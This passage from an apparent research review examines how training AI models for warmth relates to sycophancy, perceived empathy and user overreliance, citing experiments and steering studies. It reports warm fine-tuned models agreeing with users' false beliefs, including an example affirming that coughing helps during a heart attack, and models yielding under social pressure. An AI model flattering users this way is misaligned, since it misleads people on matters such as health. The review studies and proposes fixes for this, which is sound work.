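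Shi and colleagues also criticise the automatic warmth score that Ibrahim and colleagues used, which relies on GPT-2. The score matched people's judgments of which of two replies was more empathetic only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. In one example, "OK." scored higher than a long sympathetic reply. But Ibrahim and colleagues also had people rate the models' outputs, and these raters found the fine-tuned models warmer, so the change in tone was real even if the score is poor.

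### Warmth, informality and validation

The *Nature* experiment also changed several things at once, because it trained models to be informal and validating as well as empathetic. In the rewriting instructions, the researchers told GPT-4o to write "as if you were their closest and most supportive friend", with contractions and conversational asides. Any of these changes might have made the trained models less accurate.

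Shi and colleagues provide some evidence on this, although they didn't design their prompts to separate the ingredients. They gave GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B various system prompts. One asked for deep compassion above all else but didn't mention informality. Another used the close-friend instructions from the Ibrahim study. A third put accuracy first and allowed warmth as long as it never led the model to agree with a wrong claim. In the table below, accuracy is the average across TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, and empathy is a score from 1 to 5 for counselling replies.

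| System prompt | GPT-4o-mini: empathy | GPT-4o-mini: accuracy | Llama 8B: empathy | Llama 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and concise | 3.67 | 76.9% | 3.47 | 65.2% |
| Deep compassion | 4.73 | 75.8% | 4.69 | 63.2% |
| Close, informal friend | 4.34 | 72.0% | 4.67 | 56.6% |
| Accuracy first, warmth second | 3.79 | 78.3% | 3.78 | 68.8% |

The compassion prompt raised empathy at least as much as the close-friend prompt, but lowered accuracy by only 1–2 points instead of 5–9. This suggests that the informal persona of a close friend reduces accuracy more than empathy does. The evidence is limited to two small models, and the close-friend prompt was also much longer. For GPT-4o-mini, most of the loss was on TriviaQA, where Shi and colleagues required an exact match, so a correct answer in chatty wording could have been marked wrong. Exact matching can't explain Llama's losses, which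 were on the two multiple-choice tests.

The rewriting could also have introduced errors directly. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals. Even if all 50 had kept their meaning, the sample couldn't rule out changes in meaning in up to about 6% of the messages, or roughly 200. If some rewrites softened a correction, the models would have learned to do the same.

### Whether the result applies to today's assistants

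Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that commercial developers may use more elaborate training than a single round of fine-tuning. They also acknowledge that messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be rare, in which case the tests would overstate the risk. They don't claim that every way of making a model warmer will have the same effect.

The researchers reply to these objections by pointing out that the effect appeared in five models of very different sizes, and to a lesser degree with system prompts alone. They trained the models on ordinary conversations, whereas a companion app might train on more intimate ones. Many small developers of such apps will probably use similarly simple fine-tuning, even if the largest companies don't. The tests also avoided personal advice, where there is often no clear right answer, but the researchers found early signs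 that warm models were too ready to affirm users there as well.

The age of the models matters more than the rarity of disclosures, because the 7.43-point rise was for questions without any disclosure. All five models date from 2024, and OpenAI has since removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of 2026 models, although it didn't retrain any of them. A simulated user pressured eight models over five messages, for example by insisting on a claim or citing personal experience. A language model scored each conversation separately for sycophancy and for failing to properly acknowledge the user's feelings and circumstances. With an ordinary system prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26–64% of the conversations designed to test for it. Seven of the eight failed to properly acknowledge the user in at most 5.5% of the relevant conversations.

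The exception was Grok 4.6, which had the lowest sycophancy rate (26.2%) but failed to acknowledge the user properly in 26.4% of conversations. A model does not have to be cold to resist pressure almost this well, since GPT-6 Astra had a sycophancy rate of 27.4% and failed to acknowledge the user properly in only 0.9% of conversations.

A prompt that told the models to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy sharply but made them colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while its rate of failing to acknowledge users rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested four models with a prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth. With it, Gemini's sycophancy rate fell to 24.9% and Astra's to 8.2%, and each of the four failed to acknowledge the user in at most 2 of 110 conversations. This prompt avoided most of the apparent trade-off without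 retraining, but the researchers had tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

Other tests suggest that newer models can still give way to users. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that sycophancy became less common between Gemini 2.0 and 3.0 but reduced truthfulness more when it occurred. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) scored answers about dementia care against seven criteria. Between the lowest and highest levels of social pressure in the prompt, GPT-5's average score fell from 7.0 to 4.0 and Mistral Large's from 6.0 to 0.2. Neither study varied the models' warmth, so neither shows whether a warmer tone would make this worse.

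### A warm and correct answer

A project page by Ibrahim and colleagues gives an example in which agreeing with the user could kill someone. When asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack, most models say that this is a hoax, but a warm model might answer that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

Suppose a user writes that their father died of a heart attack, that they live alone and feel low, and that they think coughing hard would stop an attack. A reply can be warm, informal and correct:

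> I'm so sorry about your dad. It makes sense to want a plan when you live alone. But coughing won't stop a heart attack, and trying it could delay getting help. If you get chest pain or pressure that doesn't go away, call an ambulance right away, even if you're not sure it's a heart attack. If it'd help, we can write out the steps for you to keep by the phone.

The reply expresses sympathy for the user's loss and their wish for a plan, both of which are real, but not for the belief about coughing. It corrects that belief in one short sentence, without a hedge such as "some people find", and the medical advice would be the same without the first two sentences. The reply also doesn't tell the user that they must be terrified, which they never said. Pulipaka and colleagues score replies for all these qualities, requiring a clear conclusion, acknowledgement of what the user shared, and no invented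 or exaggerated feelings.

### Why warmth and agreement go together

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible causes. One is that warm phrasing in human writing is linked to a reluctance to contradict. The other is that human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training. Either way, training a model to be warmer could unintentionally make it agree with users more.

A made-up case shows how. Suppose that when users state a false belief, a model's replies divide like this:

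| | Agrees with the user | Corrects the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | 15% | 35% |
| **Cool** | 5% | 45% |

Half of the model's replies to false beliefs are warm. It agrees with the false belief in 30% of the warm replies and 10% of the cool ones, or 20% overall. Suppose training makes each warm reply ten times as likely relative to each cool one. The share of warm replies rises to 91%, and agreement with false beliefs rises to 28%, although nothing in the training rewarded agreement.

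*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves the general result that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are more common among high-scoring replies than among all replies. In the example, the high-scoring replies are the warm ones, and 30% of them are sycophantic, compared with 20% of all replies.

### Rewarding both, and training on warm disagreement

Ibrahim and colleagues propose, as one remedy, rewarding accuracy along with warmth. In the made-up case, if training also makes each correct reply ten times as likely relative to each reply that agrees with a false belief, such agreement falls to 4%, while 89% of replies are still warm. Hardly any warmth is lost because the model could already write warm corrections, and training only had to make them more likely.

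The accuracy reward has to detect real errors. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with a reward from a judge model that mainly rated empathy. The judge's ratings of qualities such as clarity and accuracy counted for less, and it had no reference answers to check against. The score for empathy in counselling rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. TriviaQA accuracy and honesty under pressure each fell by about 6 points, while TruthfulQA didn't change and MedQA rose by 2 points. This was a single run on one model, so the small changes may be noise. The training prompts were emotional messages, which seldom give a model the chance to get a fact wrong. A better test would reward both warmth and verified correctness on factual questions from users who are upset or mistaken.

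The other proposal is to train on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. This would help most when a model hardly ever writes a warm correction, since a reward can only strengthen replies that the model already produces. Whether it works is still unknown. The nearest attempt is the second experiment by Shi and colleagues, in which the examples that countered sycophancy had a firm tone rather than a warm one. It raised the share of opinion questions on which Llama didn't side with the user from 3.7% to 9.6%, which is still very low.

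Open character training is another possible method. *A list of research directions in character training* credits Maiya and colleagues (2025) with the first open-source version. A stronger model acts as a teacher, with a written constitution in its context, and another model learns to match the teacher's behaviour without seeing the constitution. The method is similar to Anthropic's approach to Claude's character. The constitution could ask for both warmth and plain correction, so that the teacher's replies show both. A developer would still need to measure accuracy before and after training, because a teacher that softens corrections would pass on that habit.

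### Steering warmth and sycophancy separately

Researchers can also change a trait while a model is writing, without retraining the model. They record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for texts that show the trait and for texts that don't. Subtracting the average for texts without the trait from the average for texts with it gives a direction, v, that represents the trait. Adding αv to the model's activations strengthens the trait if α is positive and weakens it if α is negative.

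Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted "persona vectors" for traits including sycophancy. According to *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), they showed that the vectors could be used to monitor and alter how strongly a model expressed a trait. A developer could use the vectors during warmth training to check whether sycophancy was rising along with warmth.

Steering couldn't separate warmth from agreement if they shared a single direction. Sycophancy itself seems to have several parts. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) found different directions for agreeing with something false, agreeing with something true and praising the user excessively. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that they could steer each behaviour independently. A developer could therefore make a warm assistant less likely to agree with false claims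 without making it contradict users who are right.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) measures this. At a steering strength of 1, the model's rate of sycophantic agreement was 33%, while it still agreed with 78% of correct statements about hard facts. At a strength of 2, those rates fell to 9% and 72%. At 4, the model's output began to break down.

Warmth is harder to separate from sycophancy. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, steered both traits in Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. Higher percentages mean more of the trait:

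| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, using the ordinary directions | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, using separated directions | 51.5% | 42–43% |

Reducing sycophancy more than halved warmth. Increasing warmth had almost no effect on sycophancy, but sycophancy was already so high that it had little room to rise. To separate the traits, Ogasawara and colleagues changed the coordinates they used to describe the activations, so that moving along one trait's axis did not change the model's position on the other. This recovered 12 or 13 points of warmth at the same level of sycophancy. The model was still much less warm than before steering, so the two traits were only partly separable.

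A more indirect method is to steer the model towards a persona. *Playing Devil's Advocate* did this with ready-made vectors for roles such as a sceptic and a judge. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), vectors for doubting and scrutinising personas achieved 68–98% of the reduction in sycophancy that targeted steering did, and the model stayed accurate when the user was right. A sceptic may also sound colder, so a developer would have to measure warmth as well. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction"* itself searched two small models and found no direction that could reliably control whether they gave in to pushback, so steering results from one model may not carry over to another.

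### Whether the training carries over

A model can learn to disagree warmly in training and still give in to users in situations the training didn't cover. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes a similar problem in Anthropic's safety research, where training a model on scenarios close to those in a test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Similarly, a model trained to reject false answers to trivia questions might do well on trivia but still praise a bad business plan.

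Training can also change more than developers intend. In the *Nature* experiment, training on style alone seems to have affected factual accuracy. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that one reason to study the internal workings of models at Anthropic is to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Until developers can predict these side effects, they have to test for them.

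Such a test needs more than single questions. In the conversations that Pulipaka and colleagues ran, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply.

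## Perceived empathy

If training for warmth can reduce accuracy, developers need to know how it benefits users. The most studied benefit is perceived empathy. People usually rate AI replies as more empathetic than replies by doctors, volunteers or strangers, but they rate the same reply lower when they believe an AI wrote it. *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), a review of this research, adds that people still prefer to receive empathy from a human, despite the higher ratings for AI replies.

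Most of these experiments compare AI with people. Developers have to choose between warmer and plainer AI replies, and the evidence on that choice is indirect, coming mainly from the features of wording that went with higher ratings.

### Third parties and recipients

Researchers measure perceived empathy with rating scales, but the questions differ between studies. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) had health professionals rate "the empathy or bedside manner provided" from 1 to 5. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) averaged ratings of whether a reply reflected the person's emotional state, was compassionate and was not impersonal. These questions are all about the reply, whereas *People choose to receive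 human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) also asked how the reader felt, with statements such as "Reading this response makes me feel cared for".

Only the recipient can say whether a reply correctly recognized their feelings. A third party can see that a reply mentions fear but can't tell whether the person was afraid. In the Ayers study, ChatGPT told someone who had swallowed a toothpick, "It's understandable that you may be feeling paranoid". Three professionals gave that reply an average of 4.33 for empathy, but the recipient might have taken offence at "paranoid" unless they had used the word first.

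### Doctors, volunteers and chatbots

Ayers and colleagues took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer strangers, and had ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) answer them too. Three professionals compared each pair of replies without knowing who wrote which. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of comparisons and rated its empathy at 3.65, compared with 2.15 for the doctors.

ChatGPT's replies were also four times as long, at 211 words on average against 52. To test whether length explained the result, the researchers looked only at the longest quarter of the doctors' replies, and the professionals still preferred ChatGPT 62% of the time. But that quarter included doctors' replies as short as about 62 words, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168. The test therefore still compared short replies with long ones, so we can't tell how much of the empathy gap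 came from length.

The raters also co-wrote the paper, and they may have guessed which replies came from ChatGPT. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a similar comparison of answers about medicines, three evaluators identified the chatbot's answers at least 98.6% of the time.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, separated the wording from the reader's beliefs about who wrote it. They showed 65 of the same exchanges to 1,454 people, who each read one question and one reply while imagining that they were the patient. The researchers told some of them the true author and others the wrong one. Average empathy ratings, from 1 to 5, were:

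| | Told a doctor wrote it | Told a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT's reply** | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| **Doctor's reply** | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's wording raised empathy ratings by about one point, and the doctor label raised them by about 0.3. The label figure is less certain because the researchers excluded about 40% of recruits, including those who misremembered the stated author. The groups told that the author was a chatbot ended up half the size of the others.

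Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a stronger standard of human empathy than volunteers answering strangers on Reddit. Across four experiments, 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one human reply and one by GPT-4. The human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten online participants in the earlier experiments, and from five trained volunteers at Toronto crisis lines later on. Readers who didn't know who wrote each reply chose GPT-4's over the crisis-line volunteers' 74% of the time, and those who did know chose it 62% of the time. Knowing also cut GPT-4's lead on the 5-point compassion scale from 0.83 to 0.38.

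The crisis volunteers had trained for telephone calls, not writing, and readers found their replies no more compassionate than those of the selected online participants. So readers rated GPT-4 above ten good amateur writers, but we don't know how it would compare with a therapist in conversation.

Perceived empathy also differs between models. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026) compared newer models on health questions from Reddit. Its assessors disagreed that replies were empathetic significantly more often for GPT-5 than for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This fits users' complaints that GPT-5 was cold.

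### What recipients report

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with, then sent them a reply written by a person or an AI. Recipients felt more heard by the AI's replies than by the human ones, but less heard when they believed an AI had written the reply. When the replies were labelled accurately, the two effects cancelled out, and people felt about equally heard by either source.

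In four studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants choosing between human and AI replies picked the human 57–62% of the time, but rated the AI's replies higher when they picked those. In the last study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI would respond to each. An AI or another online participant then replied to up to two of the situations.

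The table compares the AI's lead in empathy or compassion ratings across these experiments. In every row, readers knew who had written each reply.

| Who gave the ratings | Human writers | AI's lead, in points | Lead as a share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People imagining they were the patient (Ruben) | Doctors on Reddit | 0.72 | 18% |
| Third parties (Ovsyannikova) | Selected online participants or crisis volunteers | 0.27–0.50 | 7–13% |
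| People imagining the situation (Wenger) | Undergraduate research assistants | 0.83 | 14% |
| People imagining the situation (Wenger) | Selected online participants and crisis volunteers | 0.18 | 3% |
| People with a real situation of their own (Wenger) | Online participants | 0.26 | 4% |

The second and fourth rows use the same collection of replies. The AI's lead was at least twice as large among third parties as among people who imagined the trouble was their own. The comparison is imperfect because the studies asked slightly different questions and Wenger's participants rated only the replies they had chosen, but it suggests that third-party ratings exaggerate what a recipient would feel.

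The comparison in the last row has a separate weakness, because each person's human and AI replies were about different problems. People may have chosen to share the more painful problems with a human.

### What an AI label changes

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote every reply to participants' own emotional experiences, and the researchers labeled each reply as coming from either an AI or a human. People found the replies labeled human more empathetic and supportive, but rated them lower if they suspected that an AI had helped.

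In the first study, the label made a difference of 0.34 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen rating from the "human" group would be higher than one from the "AI" group roughly 60% of the time. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with 272 people and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found a difference of 0.47, so better models evidently hadn't removed the penalty. Involving a human may not remove it either. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated the same advice as less empathetic when it was labeled "AI", and by almost exactly as much when it was labeled "human + AI".

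The penalty depends on what the reply expresses. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, Rubin and colleagues had the AI write three kinds of replies, which emphasised understanding the person's emotions, sharing them, or showing concern for the person. The label hardly affected ratings of the replies that showed understanding, but it lowered ratings of the other two kinds. Zhao found much the same pattern.

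An AI label can also help. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, had 499 people discuss an unpleasant encounter with the same GPT-4o chatbot, telling half of them that it was a hotline worker. Beforehand, participants rated AI's capacity for empathy at 2.8 out of 7 and humans' at 6.2. Afterwards they rated the chat on a scale where 50 meant "as empathetic as I expected". Those who knew it was an AI gave it 72, and the others gave it 65. In another experiment, people also considered the support more effective when they believed it came from an AI.

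These results don't necessarily conflict with Rubin's. A reader can find an AI less empathetic than a person and still be more pleasantly surprised by it. People who expected a trained hotline worker may also have been disappointed to get a chatbot's prose.

Raveendhran and Foulk found that people who received a single message from a real AI feared being judged less than people who received one from a real person (1.39 against 1.74 out of 5), another advantage that has little to do with tone. The two groups' mood, anxiety and stress afterwards did not differ significantly overall.

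### The wording that conveys care

Ruben and colleagues had trained coders score 13 features of the forum replies from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). The biggest differences between ChatGPT and the doctors were in signs of attention, more than in sympathetic phrases:

| Feature | ChatGPT | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 |
| Responds to the person's own details | 2.41 | 1.56 |
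| Uses collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 |
| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| Validates feelings or expresses concern | 1.81 | 1.19 |
| Reassures | 1.75 | 1.46 |
| Praises the person for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 |

Two groups of features predicted higher empathy ratings for ChatGPT's replies. The first was validation, reassurance, praise and attention to the person's details, and the second was an unhurried manner and collaborative language. Medical detail and step-by-step guidance did not predict higher ratings. Together, all the feature groups explained 22% of the variation in ChatGPT's ratings, compared with 62% for the doctors', even though ChatGPT's replies varied more in how much they validated feelings. Validation may matter most when a reply would otherwise be curt, but a correlation across 65 replies can't establish that.

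Ruben and colleagues give examples that doctors could copy. "It's understandable that you're feeling anxious" names a feeling and validates it, and "You mentioned that this has been going on for several months" shows that the writer read the message. Asking for more detail can have a similar effect. Ovsyannikova and colleagues counted such questions as a sign of understanding and report that GPT-4 asked for details more actively than the crisis volunteers.

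Holding back advice also seems to help when someone is describing a hard situation. Yin and colleagues had third parties rate the replies in their study and found that the AI concentrated on emotional support, while people offered too many practical suggestions. The patients on Reddit, however, had asked what to do, so a sympathetic reply without advice would not have given them what they needed.

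Readers also respond to apparent effort. Wenger's participants thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the human ones, and replies that seemed more effortful got much higher empathy ratings. It isn't clear what people meant by an AI's effort. If they inferred it from length and detail, they were relying on features that a model can produce with almost no effort.

### Wording that puts readers off

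Since people discount shared feeling and concern when they know it comes from an AI, the riskiest phrases are those that claim an inner life. Some annotators even dislike an AI saying that it's sorry. Wenger and colleagues found that the AI's lead was larger for replies that expressed concern than for replies that shared in the experience. Claiming to have lived through something similar is riskier still, because the claim is false as well as unconvincing.

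Suppose a user writes that their employer has passed them over for promotion a second time, after six months of covering a colleague's job. "I feel your pain, and I know how much that stings" claims a feeling and a memory. This reply claims neither:

> That's the second time, and you'd been covering someone else's job for six months. Anyone would find that hard to take. Do you want to work out what to say to your manager, or talk it through first?

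It repeats the details that make this case worse than an ordinary disappointment, and it lets the user decide whether to have advice.

Warm replies can also be patronising if they assume feelings that the user doesn't have, as GPT-5.2 Instant's sometimes did. These experiments can't show how often that happens, because the researchers hardly asked participants about it. Wenger and colleagues point out that most of their questions invited positive judgements, and that the AI's replies might also have scored high on words such as "disturbing" if they had asked about those.

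### When a formal reply feels caring

A formal reply can convey empathy. ChatGPT's replies in the Ayers study were fairly formal ("It is important to have a thorough evaluation by a cardiologist"), while many of the doctors' were casual, such as "Sounds like you will be fine" to someone who had splashed bleach in an eye. Evaluators rated ChatGPT's replies much more empathetic, although the study didn't vary formality separately from length and content.

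Two of ChatGPT's sample replies were similarly formal but received different empathy scores. One user had found a lump on his penis and feared cancer. ChatGPT offered no sympathy, but it told him what to do before Monday and assured him that the vast majority of such lumps are benign. Its reply scored 3.33 for empathy, compared with 1.67 for the doctor's. Another user reported bleeding and a painful swelling. ChatGPT listed possible causes, including anal cancer, without any reassurance, and its reply scored 2.00. Three raters judged each reply, so the scores are rough.

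The first example also suggests that formality might sometimes be kinder. Someone describing an intimate symptom may be embarrassed, and a chatty reply could make that worse. Impersonal wording keeps the respectful distance that Brown and Levinson call negative politeness. A recently bereaved person might likewise prefer a restrained reply to a breezy one. These are predictions from theory, which researchers would still have to test by giving recipients formal and casual versions of the same caring reply.

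### Whether the benefit lasts

Most of these experiments measured reactions immediately after a single reply or a short chat. Raveendhran and Foulk say they don't know how long their effects last, and Wenger and colleagues leave repeated use to future work.

Repetition is one reason to expect some of the benefit to fade. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* sorted empathetic wording into ten tactics, such as validating and paraphrasing, and compared 3,265 replies by six models with 1,290 by people. A single sequence of tactics fitted 83–90% of the models' replies (60–83% in a separate sample), while people's replies were more varied. A participant who sees one such reply can't notice the pattern, but a user who brings an assistant ten problems might get the same sequence eight or nine times, and could reasonably start to skip the opening.

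Another reason is that expectations change. If AI support seems effective partly because people expect little of it, their surprise should wear off as they get used to it. Familiarity could also make AI support seem more effective, since Wenger and colleagues cite evidence that good experiences with AI reduce people's aversion to it.

### Where a warm default helps

The case for warmth is strongest when a user has described something painful. In all four of Ovsyannikova's experiments, the AI's lead over human writers was larger for bad experiences than for good ones (0.85 points versus 0.32 in the first). A default reply that acknowledges the trouble in a sentence, using the user's own details, has the features that went with higher ratings without claiming to share the feeling.

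None of these experiments tested unemotional requests, such as converting a file or checking a formula. These requests give the assistant no feeling to validate, so sympathy either just adds words or attributes to the user a feeling they haven't expressed. Attention to the details the user gives is still useful, and a neutral reply can show it just as well.

Many health and money questions fall in between, because the user is worried but mainly wants an answer. For these, the Reddit replies support giving an unhurried answer that addresses the specific fear and includes next steps. It is unknown whether opening such an answer with "I'm sorry to hear that" adds anything.

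Some of what people value in AI support, such as its availability, doesn't depend on the default tone, and a plainer assistant would offer it too. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Desmond Ong, who led a review of this research, mentions being able to text an AI at 2 a.m. and get a long, patient response.

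## Trust and overreliance

People may be less inclined to check a reply that makes them feel understood, even when it is wrong. In experiments, friendliness raised people's trust in an assistant somewhat but barely changed how often they acted on its answers. Confident wording, apparent competence and agreement with the user had larger effects, and a formal assistant can show all three.

### Measuring trust and reliance

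Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure by asking people how capable or honest a system seems. Reliance is behaviour, such as submitting the system's answer as one's own or skipping a search to check it. Someone can trust an assistant and still look up everything it tells them about their medication. In *Rel-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured reliance because researchers can observe it, whereas trust depends on people's mental states.

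Relying on an assistant is often sensible. Overreliance means accepting its answer when the answer is wrong, and we can measure it as a share:

overreliance = wrong answers that users accept / all wrong answers that users receive

Overreliance means accepting the assistant's wrong answers. If users receive 20 wrong answers and accept 12, the overreliance rate is 60%. Underreliance means rejecting correct answers. To measure overreliance, a study has to include answers known to be wrong, and most studies of tone don't. It also needs a group that works without the assistant, because someone who accepts a wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone.

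### What friendliness changes

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 58 people chatted with versions of Gemini 2.0 prompted to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. On a 7-point scale, trust was 2.3 points higher at maximal competence than at minimal competence, but only 0.6 points higher at maximal warmth than at minimal warmth. Almost all of the gain in trust from warmth came between the minimal and medium levels. Warmth had a larger effect on how human the chatbot seemed (1.3 points), which competence didn't significantly change.

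Another 57 people saw versions that varied in empathy. Replies that recognised the person's feelings raised trust by about half a point, while replies that claimed to share those feelings made no significant difference to it.

Most participants were young adults (average age 21). The less competent versions probably gave worse answers, so the lower trust in them may have been justified. The results suggest that making a curt default moderately warm could increase trust a little, and that adding more warmth would have almost no further effect.

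A human-like tone has less consistent effects. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) showed 2,165 Americans a simulated assistant's answers to preset questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", and half the participants also heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud.

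The voice raised ratings of accuracy. Using "I" had no overall effect, although it led people to rate answers about medications as more accurate and less risky, and answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. Neither the voice nor the pronoun changed how trustworthy people found the system overall, or generally affected whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of human-like design, cites this study among its evidence that first-person pronouns increase credibility, a broader claim than the study's findings support.

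People may also worry less about a system they enjoy. *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (KU News, October 2026) describes a survey of 277 voice assistant users by Andrew Chen and colleagues. People who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more perceived less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness had no direct link with perceived risk. Chen suggests that people can't easily judge the technology behind an assistant, so they go by how comfortable it makes them feel. But a survey can't establish cause, and people who don't worry about security may enjoy these devices more.

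Zhou and colleagues measured what people did with an answer, which none of these three studies did. They used a trivia game with 50 players in each experiment. Players saw a question and the start of an agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's…", with the answer hidden. They could either rely on the agent, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up later, for no points. Two agents used the same phrases, but one opened half its replies with a greeting.

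| Greeting | Change in perceived warmth | Change in perceived competence | Change in reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm happy to help!" | +49% | +7% | +2.9% |
| "I'm glad you're interested in geography!" | +45% | +15% | +2.5% |
| "Thank you for the question!" | +34% | +10% | +1.1% |
| "I'm here to help." | +26% | +3% | +0.1% |
| "I can assist with you that." | +13% | +5% | +1.7% |
| Average | +33% | +8% | +1.7% |

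The greetings made the agent seem much warmer, but players relied on it only slightly more. Zhou and colleagues emphasise a much larger figure, a 30% difference in reliance between players who found the agent more competent and those who found it less so. That is a correlation across players, and the greetings didn't produce a difference that large. In another experiment, the subject of the question affected reliance more than any greeting did. When an agent sounded moderately confident, players relied on it for 58.5% of mathematics questions but 49.6% of law questions.

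Human-like design can reduce an agent's influence. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* reports experiments in which people became less likely to cooperate with a human-like agent over time, while cooperation with a robotic one held steady. This may be because human-like wording raises expectations, so a single failure causes sharper anger, as *Humanizing Machines* reports.

### Confidence and doubt

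The confidence that an answer expresses has a far larger effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Share of people who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
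| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |
| "With high certainty it's" | 92% |

The conversational and impersonal phrases had the same rates when they expressed similar confidence. However, all the listed rates are multiples of 4%, so each is probably based on about 25 choices, too few to detect small differences between phrases.

People also interpret a phrase in light of how the assistant usually talks. In a further experiment by Zhou and colleagues, players relied on moderately confident phrases about 5 points more often when a usually hesitant agent used them than when a usually certain one did. For "I'm pretty sure it's…", the gap was 20%. If an assistant's default tone is very confident, users may therefore take a mild hedge as a warning. But only 40% of players wanted to play another round with the hesitant agent, compared with 74% for the certain one.

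*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to measuring overreliance directly. In it, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions. In two of these three groups, half the AI's answers began by expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The answers were otherwise the same across the three groups.

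The paper reports how often people agreed with the AI and how often their own answers were correct. Overreliance can be estimated from these two figures. Let R be the share of right AI answers that people accept and W the share of wrong ones. Half the AI's answers were wrong, so agreement is (R + W)/2. People answered correctly when they accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one, so accuracy is (R + 1 − W)/2. Subtracting the second from the first gives W − 1/2, so

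W = agreement − accuracy + 50 percentage points

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Estimated share of wrong AI answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 34% |
| AI, no doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 67% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 60% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 52% |

The last column is approximate because the other two contain estimates from statistical models, not raw counts. It is consistent with the paper's exploratory analysis, in which first-person doubt reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. The improvement with impersonal doubt was not statistically significant. People without the AI gave the same wrong answers about a third of the time, so the AI's influence accounts for about half of the 67%.

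By the same arithmetic, people accepted 95% of right answers that expressed no doubt and 98% of those that expressed first-person doubt, so there is no sign that doubt caused underreliance. This is surprising, because Kim and colleagues assigned the doubt at random, so it gave no clue about which answers were wrong. It may have made people more careful overall. In the group that saw first-person doubt, people were about as accurate on the answers without it (73.6%) as on those with it (75.7%). They searched the internet for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others.

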